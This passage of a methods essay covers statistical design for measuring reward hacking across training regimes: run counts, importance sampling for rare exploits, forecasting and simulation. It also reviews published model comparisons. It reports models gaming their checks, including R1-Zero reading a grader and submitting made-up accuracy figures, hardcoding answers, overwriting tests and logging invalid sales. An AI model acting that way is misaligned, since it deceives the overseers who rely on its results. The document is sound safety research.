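These totals leave out the cost of having people check the labels. If the detector catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes, about 3.4% of episodes would be flagged. A reviewer who is paid $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each flag would add $1 per flag. That raises the average cost of an episode from 1 cent to 4.4 cents and lowers the best number of episodes per run to around 300.

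A large laboratory might pay $100,000 per run and $5 per episode. The budgets below assume that both regimes cost the same and that failed runs add 46% to training costs, as they did for Cheng and colleagues. The budgets also include $1,000 for reading 1,000 unflagged episodes.

| | Small laboratory | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per arm | 21 | 18 |
| Episodes per run | 300 | 1,000 |
| Training | $2,520 | $3.6 million |
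| Failed runs | $1,160 | $1.7 million |
| Episodes and review | $1,550 | $180,000 |
| Total | $5,200 | $5.4 million |

The small laboratory spends almost a third of its money on measurement and the large one about 3%. If the large laboratory had only $1 million, it could afford four runs per arm, which would cost $840,000 in total and leave little for failures. Its chance of detecting the 2-point difference would be about one in five. For 80% power, the difference would have to be about 5 points.

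Even organizations with large budgets repeat few of their longest runs. Khatri and colleagues ran their final recipe three times at 16,000 GPU-hours per run, which together used about an eighth of the project's total. From these runs they estimated an error margin of ±0.02 on the pass rate a recipe would eventually reach, and they used it to compare other recipes that they ran only once.

### What cheaper replicates leave out

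**Branching from a shared checkpoint.** Raoof and colleagues saved the cost of repeating the distillation by starting their main reinforcement-learning runs from one distilled model, which leaves out the variation from distillation. The best number of reinforcement-learning runs per checkpoint follows from the same kind of calculation as before:

√[(cost of fine-tuning/cost of RL) · (variance from RL/variance from fine-tuning)].

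One of Raoof and colleagues' smaller fine-tuning runs took 160 GPU-hours, or about $520 at the H100 price, compared with $2,100 for reinforcement learning. If both stages add equal variance, the formula gives 0.5 reinforcement-learning runs per fine-tuned model, so every reinforcement-learning run should have its own fine-tuned model. This would raise the price of a replicate by only a quarter. Fine-tuning can also be the more expensive stage. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,205 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for the released reinforcement-learning run. With equal variance, the formula then gives about five reinforcement-learning runs per fine-tuned model.

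**Low-rank adapters** are small sets of added weights that researchers train while leaving the original weights fixed. The Qwen3-4B runs used them. In Chung and Du's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adapters matched Chung and Du's own method at the best learning rate (68.8% on a math test), but scored 64.8% at a higher rate and crashed at an even higher one. Other ways of saving memory can change the result too. Chung and Du's method updates all the weights but compresses the gradients, and its 7-billion-parameter models averaged 43.0% (±0.2) on math tests, compared with 40.1% (±0.7) for ordinary training. With three seeds per method, the smaller spread could be luck. Still, researchers who plan to use full training in production should not assume that adapter runs have the same average or spread.

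**Shorter runs** can end before a rare behavior becomes common. In one set of Prime Intellect's runs, the planted word "midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them by step 18. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% and still rising when training stopped at step 100. Qwen3-4B runs of 40 or 50 steps would have ended before the models exploited the loophole regularly, so the regime would have looked safe.

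Khatri and colleagues found that methods which look better with little compute can be worse with more. They could predict the second half of a stable run by fitting a curve to the first half. But that curve describes a smoothly rising pass rate, so it cannot predict the rise of an exploit the model has not yet tried.

**Smaller models.** A smaller, cheaper model can show that a regime is capable of causing exploitation, but its rates and its ranking of regimes may not carry over to a larger model. Prime Intellect also tested a prompt that allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern. The 1-billion-parameter model began using the planted word at step 51 with this prompt and at step 64 without it. The 3-billion-parameter model began at step 66 without the prompt, but had not begun by step 100 with it. These appear to be single runs, so the seed could explain the difference. Model families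 may also differ. In supervised fine-tuning experiments for EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models extended a habit of exploiting to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Yet Golechha and colleagues' GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, while their Olmo models did.

**Replicating only the main comparison.** *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, used three seeds for its main results and one seed for tests of individual settings, with 48 GPU-hours per arm. The baseline averaged 33.3% across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the single runs vary as much, a gap of less than about 2 points between two of them could easily be chance. All the single-seed tests also share one baseline run, so an unusually good baseline run would have made every alternative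 look worse.

**Matching seeds or data order.** Researchers can pair runs across the two arms, using the same data order within each pair and a different order for each new pair. If the paired results have correlation r, the variance of the difference is multiplied by 1 − r. But a paired t-test on five pairs has four degrees of freedom, compared with eight for an unpaired test, so r must exceed about 0.3 before the confidence interval gets narrower. Reinforcement learning and distillation runs learn from different outputs, so their results may not be that strongly correlated. If every run uses the same data order, the study leaves out all variation due to data order.

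### When all the students share a teacher

A study might train ten reinforcement-learning models and distill ten students from one reinforcement-learning teacher. The ten students show how much distillation varies, but they all come from a single reinforcement-learning run. If a third of such runs produce a model that breaks out, the teacher has a two-in-three chance of being a model that doesn't. Its students would then probably look safe, even though students of another teacher trained the same way might not.

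In Countdown-Code, a test environment where a model can either solve a math puzzle or alter the program that checks it, Lu Wang (2026) and colleagues found that fine-tuning can teach a student model to exploit the checker even when only a small fraction of the examples contain exploits. A teacher model's effect on its students is also hard to predict from the teacher's own scores. Raoof and colleagues distilled five teachers separately into the same base model, and the students' average scores ranged from 11.9% to 18.6%. GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest model on the benchmarks, produced the weakest student.

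Suppose exploit rates have a standard deviation of 2 points between teachers and 1 point between students of the same teacher. Estimating the regime's average from ten students of one teacher gives a standard error of √(2² + 1²/10) = 2.0 points, and using a thousand students would still give 2.0. With two students from each of five teachers, the standard error is √(2²/5 + 1²/10) = 0.95 points.

Researchers can add teachers without adding reinforcement-learning runs by using each model in the reinforcement-learning arm to teach one student. They can then compare each student with its teacher, counting the two as one pair, to see how much of the teacher's exploitation the student inherits. This does not work if the teacher is a much larger model that the laboratory cannot retrain, which is common. The conclusion then applies only to distillation from that particular teacher.

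### Unequal arms

When one regime is cheaper, equal numbers of runs are not the best use of money. The most precise comparison for a given budget has

k₁/k₂ = (σ₁/σ₂) · √(C₂/C₁),

where σ is each regime's standard deviation between runs and C is the price of a run with its episodes. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, derive the part that depends on variance, and *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that the best ratio also depends on the relative costs.

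Training Cheng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took 441 GPU-hours with reinforcement learning and 47 with supervised fine-tuning. If results varied equally between runs under both methods, the formula would give three fine-tuning runs for each reinforcement-learning run, saving about 20% of the compute compared with equal numbers of runs. But reinforcement-learning results may vary more. If their standard deviation is twice as large, the best ratio falls to 1.5 and the saving to 2%.

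Two methods of the same type can also vary by different amounts across seeds. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), three seeds differed by around ten points under one reward and by a few points under another. The noisier reward would need more runs, even though each run presumably costs about the same under either reward.

The price gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning depends on the task. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), fine-tuning an agent cost $24 on one benchmark and reinforcement learning cost $108, but on another they cost $60 and $76. Distillation also has the cost of generating the teacher's traces, and researchers should divide that cost among all the students that use them.

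Extra runs in the cheaper arm lower the smallest p-value an exact test can produce. With three reinforcement-learning runs and twelve distillation runs, there are 455 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.004, compared with 0.10 for three runs per arm. However, three runs give little information about how often reinforcement learning leads to a breakout. Copas and Hooper suggest setting a minimum for each arm, such as ten, because some common analyses fail with fewer.

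### Adding runs by a rule fixed in advance

Researchers often train a few models, look at the results and then decide whether to train more. If they test at the 5% level each time and stop as soon as a difference is significant, two equally spaced looks raise the false-positive rate to about 8%, and five raise it to about 14%. With two looks, testing at the 2.9% level each time keeps the overall rate near 5%. Testing at 2.5% each time is slightly stricter and works with any valid test, including an exact permutation test.

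For example, a plan might compare the arms after 10 runs each and continue to 20 each if the difference is not yet significant. If the true difference equals the standard deviation between runs, about 46% of studies would stop at the first comparison, and the average study would use 31 runs in total instead of the 34 in a fixed design. If the difference is one and a half times the standard deviation, the average falls to about 23 runs. If there is no difference, nearly every study continues to 40 runs. This is easy to arrange when a run takes three hours, but when runs take weeks, waiting for the first batch could double the length of the study.

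For breakouts, a simpler rule is to train until the first breakout or until 29 runs have stayed clean. Twenty-nine clean runs would show that the breakout probability is below 10%. If a third of runs break out, this rule takes three runs on average, but dividing one breakout by the number of runs then overestimates the probability, giving 55% on average instead of 33%. Continuing to the second breakout and leaving that last run out of the calculation almost removes the bias, but takes about three more runs.

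Researchers can also use the early runs to estimate the spread and then recalculate how many runs they need. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* calls this an internal pilot, and warns that nobody knows how early such an estimate becomes reliable. Because the behavior may be absent from all the early runs by chance, it is safer to let the recalculation add runs to the original plan but never remove any.

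## Can the behavior be measured better without training more models?

When comparing regimes, better measurement reduces only the error that comes from sampling a finite number of episodes. In the earlier example, with an average exploit rate of 2%, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs and 1,000 episodes per run, this sampling error makes up under 5% of the total variance. Knowing every model's true rate exactly would narrow the confidence interval for the regime's average by only about 2%, and comparing this regime with one that averages 4% would still take 17 runs per arm, down from 18.

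Measurement matters much more when episodes are expensive or exploits are very rare. With $60 runs and $5 episodes, the best plan was 24 episodes per run, and sampling noise made up two thirds of the variance. If the average rate is 1 in 100,000 and the standard deviation between runs is just as large, sampling noise makes up 99% of the variance even with 1,000 episodes per run. As a rule of thumb, when the standard deviation between runs is as large as the average rate, sampling noise makes up most of the variance until each run yields more than about one exploit.

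### Sampling where exploits are common

Importance sampling takes episodes from a different model, the proposal, which exploits far more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model produces episode y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal does. With n episodes from the proposal, the estimate of the original model's exploit rate is

(1/n) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ),

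where h(yᵢ) is 1 if episode i contains an exploit and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is the episode's weight. Researchers can calculate it because a language model gives a probability for every token it writes. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever model took it, so its part of the ratio cancels.

Suppose a model exploits in 0.1% of episodes, and researchers sample from a proposal distribution that makes every exploit 500 times as likely, so half the sampled episodes contain one. Each exploit then has a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. In 200 episodes, they would see about 100 exploits, for an estimate of (100 × 0.002)/200 = 0.1%. The standard error is about 7% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 200,000 episodes to match that precision.

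This works so well because the proposal raises the rate of every exploit by the same factor. Suppose instead that the same model hardcodes answers in 0.08% of episodes and overwrites the tests in 0.02%, while the proposal overwrites the tests in half of its episodes but hardcodes answers in only 0.01%. In 98% of studies with 200 episodes, no hardcoding appears and the estimate is near 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 2%, a hardcoding episode with a weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 4%. The estimate is still correct on average, but in almost every study it is far too low, and the study's data contain no sign of the error.

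Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show where this error comes from. Relative to the square of the true rate, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the proposal's exploit rate and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different exploits. To calculate χ², take each exploit's share of all the original model's exploits, square it, divide by its share of the proposal's exploits, add up the results and subtract 1. With equal amplification, χ² is zero. In the example with hardcoding it is about 3,200, which makes the variance more than six times that of ordinary sampling with the same number of episodes.

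### Accidental exploits

EleutherAI ran into this problem with real reward hacking. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on exploits of programming problems with flawed graders, and tried to estimate the exploit rate early in training, when it was still low. To build a proposal, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning and then let it write reasoning of its own. They used the opening words of that reasoning to start the original model's attempts. Brute-force sampling gave measured rates for comparison:

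| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate, per million attempts | Measured rate, per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |

At checkpoint 1, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate came from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but sampling noise can't explain a gap that large. By checkpoint 76, the estimate had the right order of magnitude, although it exceeded one million per million, which is impossible.

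Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. Of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of the 192 exploits at checkpoint 44. The proposal began with reasoning about exploits, so it rarely produced accidental ones.

This is a serious problem for comparing training regimes. If reinforcement-learning models mostly exploit on purpose and distilled models mostly by accident, the same kind of proposal would find the exploits in one arm and miss them in the other, and the resulting bias would look like an effect of training.

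The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over early checkpoints to predict which exploits would later exceed a 10% rate, and ranked all six that did above all ten that did not. But eight of those ten came from control training on other data, and it is much easier to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that was not than to predict the outcome of a reinforcement-learning run.

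### Better proposals

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build proposals by activation steering. They average a model's internal activations over harmful examples and over safe ones, and add the difference to the activations while the model writes. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they mix in the original model's token probabilities and can switch back to the original model partway through an answer. On five open models, their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For harmful answers with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough.

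Their brute-force data also show that sampling one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When the models always chose the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

Steering requires examples of the behavior, which researchers may not have for a very rare exploit. Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, instead trains the proposal by changing the model's weights. At each step, they draw a batch from the current proposal and adjust the proposal to raise a surrogate score, such as the average log-probability of a target word. This score gives useful feedback even when the word never appears. A penalty limits how far the proposal's token probabilities move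 from the original model's, and it strengthens when the importance weights are too uneven.

They tested the method on 319 events with independently estimated probabilities, mostly the appearance of a particular token in 10 to 50 tokens of text from GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, 95% of estimates from 128 samples of the trained proposal were typically within a factor of 15. They also tested the approach from Dorman and Gillman's *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores possible outputs by repeatedly changing part of an output. It estimated moderately rare events accurately but found no cases of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

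Iterative unalignment is worth using only for very rare events, because training one proposal for a single-token event takes 38,400 samples. The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for three words appearing in a set order within ten tokens of GPT-2 text. The target is an estimate within a factor of ten 95% of the time.

| Probability of the event | Ordinary samples needed | Samples needed from the proposal | Total computing cost, including training |
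|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times higher |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times higher |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times lower |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times lower |

If exploits behaved like these events, ordinary sampling would take less compute for exploit rates of 0.01% or more. An estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten is also too coarse for most comparisons of regimes. It can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not 2% from 4%.

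Long episodes make reweighting harder, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each token's ratio typically differs from 1 by 5%, and the differences are independent, the weight typically varies by a factor of about 1.4 over 50 tokens and about 150 over 10,000. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) also objects that importance sampling causes many failures on purpose, which may be dangerous when they are severe.

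### Reversing a fine-tune

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get a proposal without training one. They start with a model before and after fine-tuning that made some failure rarer, and reverse the change. If M is the model before fine-tuning and N the model after it, the amplified model's token probabilities follow

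log P_α = log P_M + α · (log P_M − log P_N) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 the original. Higher values go beyond the original, where the failure becomes common. Over a certain range, the logarithm of the failure rate is close to a straight line in α. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore measure the rate and the slope at one high value of α and extrapolate down. They get the slope from the token probabilities of the failures, so they need only one batch of labeled attempts.

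In one test, Qwen3-8B had to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts (12.1%) failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. If the natural log of the failure rate fell by 1.5 per step, the fine-tuned model's estimated failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 1 in 32,000. Underestimating that slope by 10% would make this estimate 2.3 times too high.

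Across 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, which were as low as about 1 in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance weights to the same samples. Weighting was more accurate for short expressions, which fail in only one way, but was sometimes far off for whole functions, which can fail in several ways. This is consistent with EleutherAI's experience with accidental exploits. Researchers could try to study reward hacking by amplifying the change that reinforcement learning made to a model, but these tests involved failures that fine-tuning had made rarer.

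### Estimating from activations

Importance sampling estimates the probability of an event as zero if the proposal never produces it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) defined the general problem of low-probability estimation and looked for methods that work without finding an example. They asked how often transformers with one, two or four layers rank a particular token highest on random text, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal digits. For each model and type of input, they ran over 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities. They gave each method about 65,000 model calls to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

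Quadratic logit decomposition estimates the probability that a model will output a target token. It records the model's activations just before the model computes its output, then splits each activation into a component along a direction that favors the token and a remainder. Combining every component with every remainder turns 65,536 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the token. The method assumes that the component and the remainder are independent.

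On the four-layer model, this method's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 9, compared with about 5 for the better of two importance-sampling methods and about 14 for giving the same guess for every token. Wu and Hilton still consider activation methods promising, because finding an example can be practically impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. For instance, nobody can find an input that makes a secure hash function produce a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives the right probability.

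Those error figures depend on a calibration step that used the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) removes this step and replaces the independence assumption with multilevel splitting. The method fits a distribution to the activations, draws samples from it, and keeps those closest to producing the token, as set by a threshold. It then creates variations of the kept samples and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each threshold, so nine thresholds that each pass 10% give one in a billion.

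On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It was best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but not when underestimates counted much more. A bias toward high estimates may suit a cautious safety audit.

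All of this concerns one token from a very small model, whereas an exploit usually takes many steps. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) may suit agents better. It samples from the original model but shifts samples toward promising partial outputs, so it needs no proposal model.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

Even when the rate on the tested tasks is measured precisely, the behavior can be much more common on a task that wasn't tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. A prompt's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a single response shows the behavior. They measure p for each sampled prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, which describes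 the largest values in big samples, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and the line implies it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. One prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of at least 4.6%, and one in 100,000 at least 13%.

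Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Most of the tests on dangerous information used the probability of one specific answer, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled full answers and searched for a keyword, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases when the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

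The same method could forecast how exploitable the worst task in a large collection is, which can differ greatly between two regimes with the same average exploit rate. The forecast assumes that exploitability rises smoothly from one task to the next. METR's tests of o3 suggest that it may not, since the model exploited one RE-Bench task in every attempt but exploited tasks in less than 1% of HCAST runs.

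### Harder tasks and continuous measures

Researchers can also choose tasks on which exploits are more common, such as the hard variants in Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark. Detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% takes about 290 episodes per model, compared with 4,700 for rates of 0.5% and 1%. But exploit rates on these tasks may not predict rates in ordinary use. Gabor and colleagues' agents hardcoded answers far more often when the tests rejected valid solutions, which gave them a reason to cheat that they usually lack. A training regime could make agents hardcode more often in that situation without changing how often they do it on ordinary tasks.

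If researchers know how common each kind of task is, they can oversample exploitable tasks and still estimate the natural rate. In an earlier example, a model exploits 2% of tasks half the time and never exploits the others, so 1,000 random tasks give a standard error of 0.31 points. With 500 tasks from each group, the exploitable tasks contribute 2% × 50% = 1 point to the overall rate, with a standard error of only 0.04 points. But seeing no exploits in 500 episodes on the other tasks is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6% on those tasks, which could add almost 0.6 points to the overall rate. Researchers would need thousands of ordinary episodes to rule that out.

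Continuous measures provide information even about models that show no exploits in the sampled episodes. For example, researchers can calculate the log-probability that a model assigns to a fixed example of an exploit. This might reveal a difference between a model that exploits once in a thousand episodes and one that does so once in a million, even if neither exploits in 100 episodes.

However, the log-probability of an example may not follow the exploit rate. EleutherAI also used log-probability to predict which exploits would emerge. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.45 to 0.50, while the slope of the importance-sampling estimates scored 0.90 to 1.00. Log-probability may have done poorly partly because the examples followed the prompt directly, without the reasoning the model normally writes first. A fixed example also represents only one of many ways to write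 the same exploit.

Training can also change log-probabilities for unrelated reasons. In Nadaf's experiment, training on a matched harmless mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers almost as much as training on the harmful data did. Without that control, the whole rise would have looked like an effect of the harmful content.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) had more success probing the model directly. Its score is the rate at which the probes elicit all three components of a proposed precursor to reward hacking. The score rose about 40 training steps before the hack rate did, and when the score was below 0.1, the later hack rate stayed near its minimum.

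Researchers can check a harder task or a continuous measure against the natural exploit rate in models where that rate is high enough to measure directly. They need several models from each training regime, because a measure that tracks the exploit rate well among reinforcement-learning runs may be shifted up or down for distilled models. It would then show a difference between the regimes even if their exploit rates were equal.

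### Simulating training runs

A simulation may help predict the variation between runs, which no measurement of finished models can reduce. SimHack, by Deng and colleagues, tracks the probabilities that an attempt at each training problem is correct, an exploit, or neither. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts and updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real runs. An exploit on one problem can also raise the probability of exploits on others. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution for the onset, defined as the point when exploits reach half of all attempts.

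Deng and colleagues fitted the rules to ten runs of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and simulated 100 runs for each of eight Qwen3-4B recipes. From the target recipes they used only attempts made before training. They then compared the predictions with real runs:

| Prediction from | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs per recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

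The real runs were noisy. The medians of two groups of five differed by about 24%, so even a prediction exactly midway between them would miss each by about 12%. SimHack's error is therefore about as small as this test could show. SimHack predicted unusually early onsets only slightly better than five real runs did (a loss of 7.9% compared with 8.3%). These onsets matter most to a developer deciding how long training can safely continue.

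A model's exploit rate before training was not enough to predict the onset, since some models that exploited more at first took much longer to reach it. Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to search for a safer order of training problems, and they confirmed in real runs that the new order delayed the onset by 96.6%.

The 100 simulated runs per recipe cannot replace 100 trained models because they all depend on the same ten reference runs. An error in the fitted rules affects all of them, and a significance test that counted them as independent would be another case of pseudoreplication. The project's data cover only two known loopholes in LeetCode problems and two sizes of one model family, and SimHack cannot simulate an exploit that is missing from the runs and attempts used to fit it. It also simulates only reinforcement learning, so in a comparison with distillation it could help researchers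 choose which reinforcement-learning recipes to replicate, but not estimate the difference between the two methods.

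## What do published comparisons of reinforcement learning with other training show?

Two 2026 studies find that models with more reinforcement learning exploit their environments more often than closely related models with less of it. A third, Countdown-Code, finds that a few exploits in distillation data can determine whether later reinforcement learning leads to exploitation. All three measure individual models fairly well, but each model appears to come from a single training run, so the evidence about training regimes comes from only a few comparisons.

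### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

In Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, a model gets a command line, a Python interpreter and a multi-step job, such as searching server logs or training a small classifier. The model can also access grading scripts and files that reveal answers, and software flags runs that misuse them. DeepSeek-V3 exploited its environment 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the highest rate among 13 models. In one episode, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that the script never opened the trained classifier. The model then submitted made-up accuracy figures and an empty file.

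The two models share an architecture and pretraining, so Thaman treats them as siblings and compares them with Fisher's exact test. Each separately scored step and each chain of linked steps counts as one observation.

The design implies 275 observations per model. Four task families, each with ten instances of six steps, give 240, and 35 chains make up the rest. The published confidence intervals fit this total. For models with no exploits, Thaman reports an upper limit of 1.3%, which is the exact limit for 0 of 275. If each instance counted only once, the limit would be 4.8%. The intervals for V3 (0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%) match 2 and 38 exploits.

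The published rates fit less well. Two of 275 is 0.7%, not the published 0.6%. V3 also has a rate above zero in all four task families, which requires at least four exploits. Its rate in one family is 0.4%, which requires more than 220 observations even with a single exploit, but the design provides about 69 per family. The rates may be weighted averages, or some may come from runs the paper does not describe.

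The difference between the two models is clear despite these discrepancies. With 2 and 38 exploits, Fisher's test gives a p-value below one in 100 million. Steps from the same instance may not be independent, but even with only 75 observations per model, one exploit against ten would give p ≈ 0.009.

A claim about training regimes, however, rests on only one model per regime, so treating the 275 observations as the sample would be pseudoreplication. Thaman also notes that R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families, and calculates that chance would produce this less than once in 100,000 times if the families were independent. But the same two models attempted every family. If this run of R1-Zero happened to be unusually prone to exploiting, it would probably show that tendency in all four. The agreement across families shows that the difference between these two models holds across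 tasks, but another training run could still give a different result.

With one run per regime, luck could explain the 13.3-point gap if the standard deviation between runs were at least 4.8 points in each regime, because the gap would then be no more than 1.96 standard errors. The monitored Qwen3-4B runs varied more than that when some broke out and others stayed clean. DeepSeek has published only one R1-Zero, so how much its runs vary is unknown.

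### What else differs between the siblings

V3's post-training included reinforcement learning, according to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), although Thaman describes it as focused on supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, adds that this stage used GRPO, the same algorithm that produced R1-Zero, with rewards from both rules and models. Both models in the comparison therefore had reinforcement learning.

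R1-Zero learned from reward alone, starting from the pretrained model V3-Base, with no supervised examples of how an assistant should behave. It also had no safety training, which DeepSeek added in the last stage of its later model R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). The gap could therefore come from this missing training as well as from the rewards. A model that has never learned to follow instructions carefully might skip a required step even if it hasn't learned to pursue high scores.

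Thaman acknowledges much of this: the paper describes the comparison as observational, notes that the whole post-training pipeline differs, and says that a general claim needs more sibling pairs. Thaman still treats the result as strong evidence that post-training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more exploitation. This is clearly true of these two models, but a single pair cannot show how often it would be true of others.

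Labeling errors are a smaller concern. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and found three false alarms, all borderline cases in which a model had listed a directory. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with misses in up to 6% of unflagged runs, ten times V3's reported rate. Fifty runs over 13 models is also only about four per model, too few to show whether the rules detect one model's exploits better than another's.

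### Harder versions of the same tasks

Thaman also gave the models harder variants of every task, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits and more decoys, but the same opportunities to exploit. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Exploit rate | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
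| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models exploited more on the hard variants. If difficulty made no difference, each model's rate would be as likely to fall as to rise, and the probability that all 13 would move in the same direction would be 2/2¹³, or about 0.0002. The test is sound because each model serves as its own control and the question is about the effect of task difficulty. Roth and colleagues also found that exploitation rose with difficulty for most models in their text games. Thaman notes that the increases for the two Claude models are not individually significant, but they show that a rate of zero on easy tasks is weak evidence about the rate on harder ones.

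Difficulty also changes the apparent effect of training. R1-Zero exploited 23 times as often as V3 on standard tasks and less than six times as often on the hard variants, but the gap grew from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points. Difficulty therefore appears to narrow the difference between these models if a study reports only the ratio, and to widen it if the study reports only the gap.

### Four pairs of open models

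Comparing more pairs of models better tests whether the result generalizes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models with published weights in eight settings, three of which involve coding or command-line work. In one setting, a programming problem has a wrong unit test, so a model can pass every test only by writing code that gives a wrong answer. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. In a third, a customer-service agent can withhold the link for rating its performance from angry customers.

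In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning had the higher average exploit rate:

| Comparison model | Reasoning model | Relative increase in exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think-SFT | Olmo 3 32B Think | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 56% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral 1.2 | 56% to 170% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 56% to 170% |

One of the last two pairs had the 170% increase, and the other had an increase between the two limits.

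The same sign test can be applied with the pairs as the sample. All four pairs agree, so the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, the lowest possible with four pairs. If there were six pairs and all agreed, it would be 2/2⁶ = 0.031.

A study with six pairs would still be fragile, because one exception would raise the p-value to 0.22. If the training raises exploitation in 90% of pairs, all six pairs would show an increase only 53% of the time. With nine pairs, the result would remain significant despite one exception (p = 0.039), and power would be 77%.

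The sizes of the increases provide more information than their directions. A t-test on the logarithms of the four ratios gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.04 for any value of the fourth increase within its limits. The test assumes that the pairs are independent and that the log ratios are normally distributed, which four values are too few to check.

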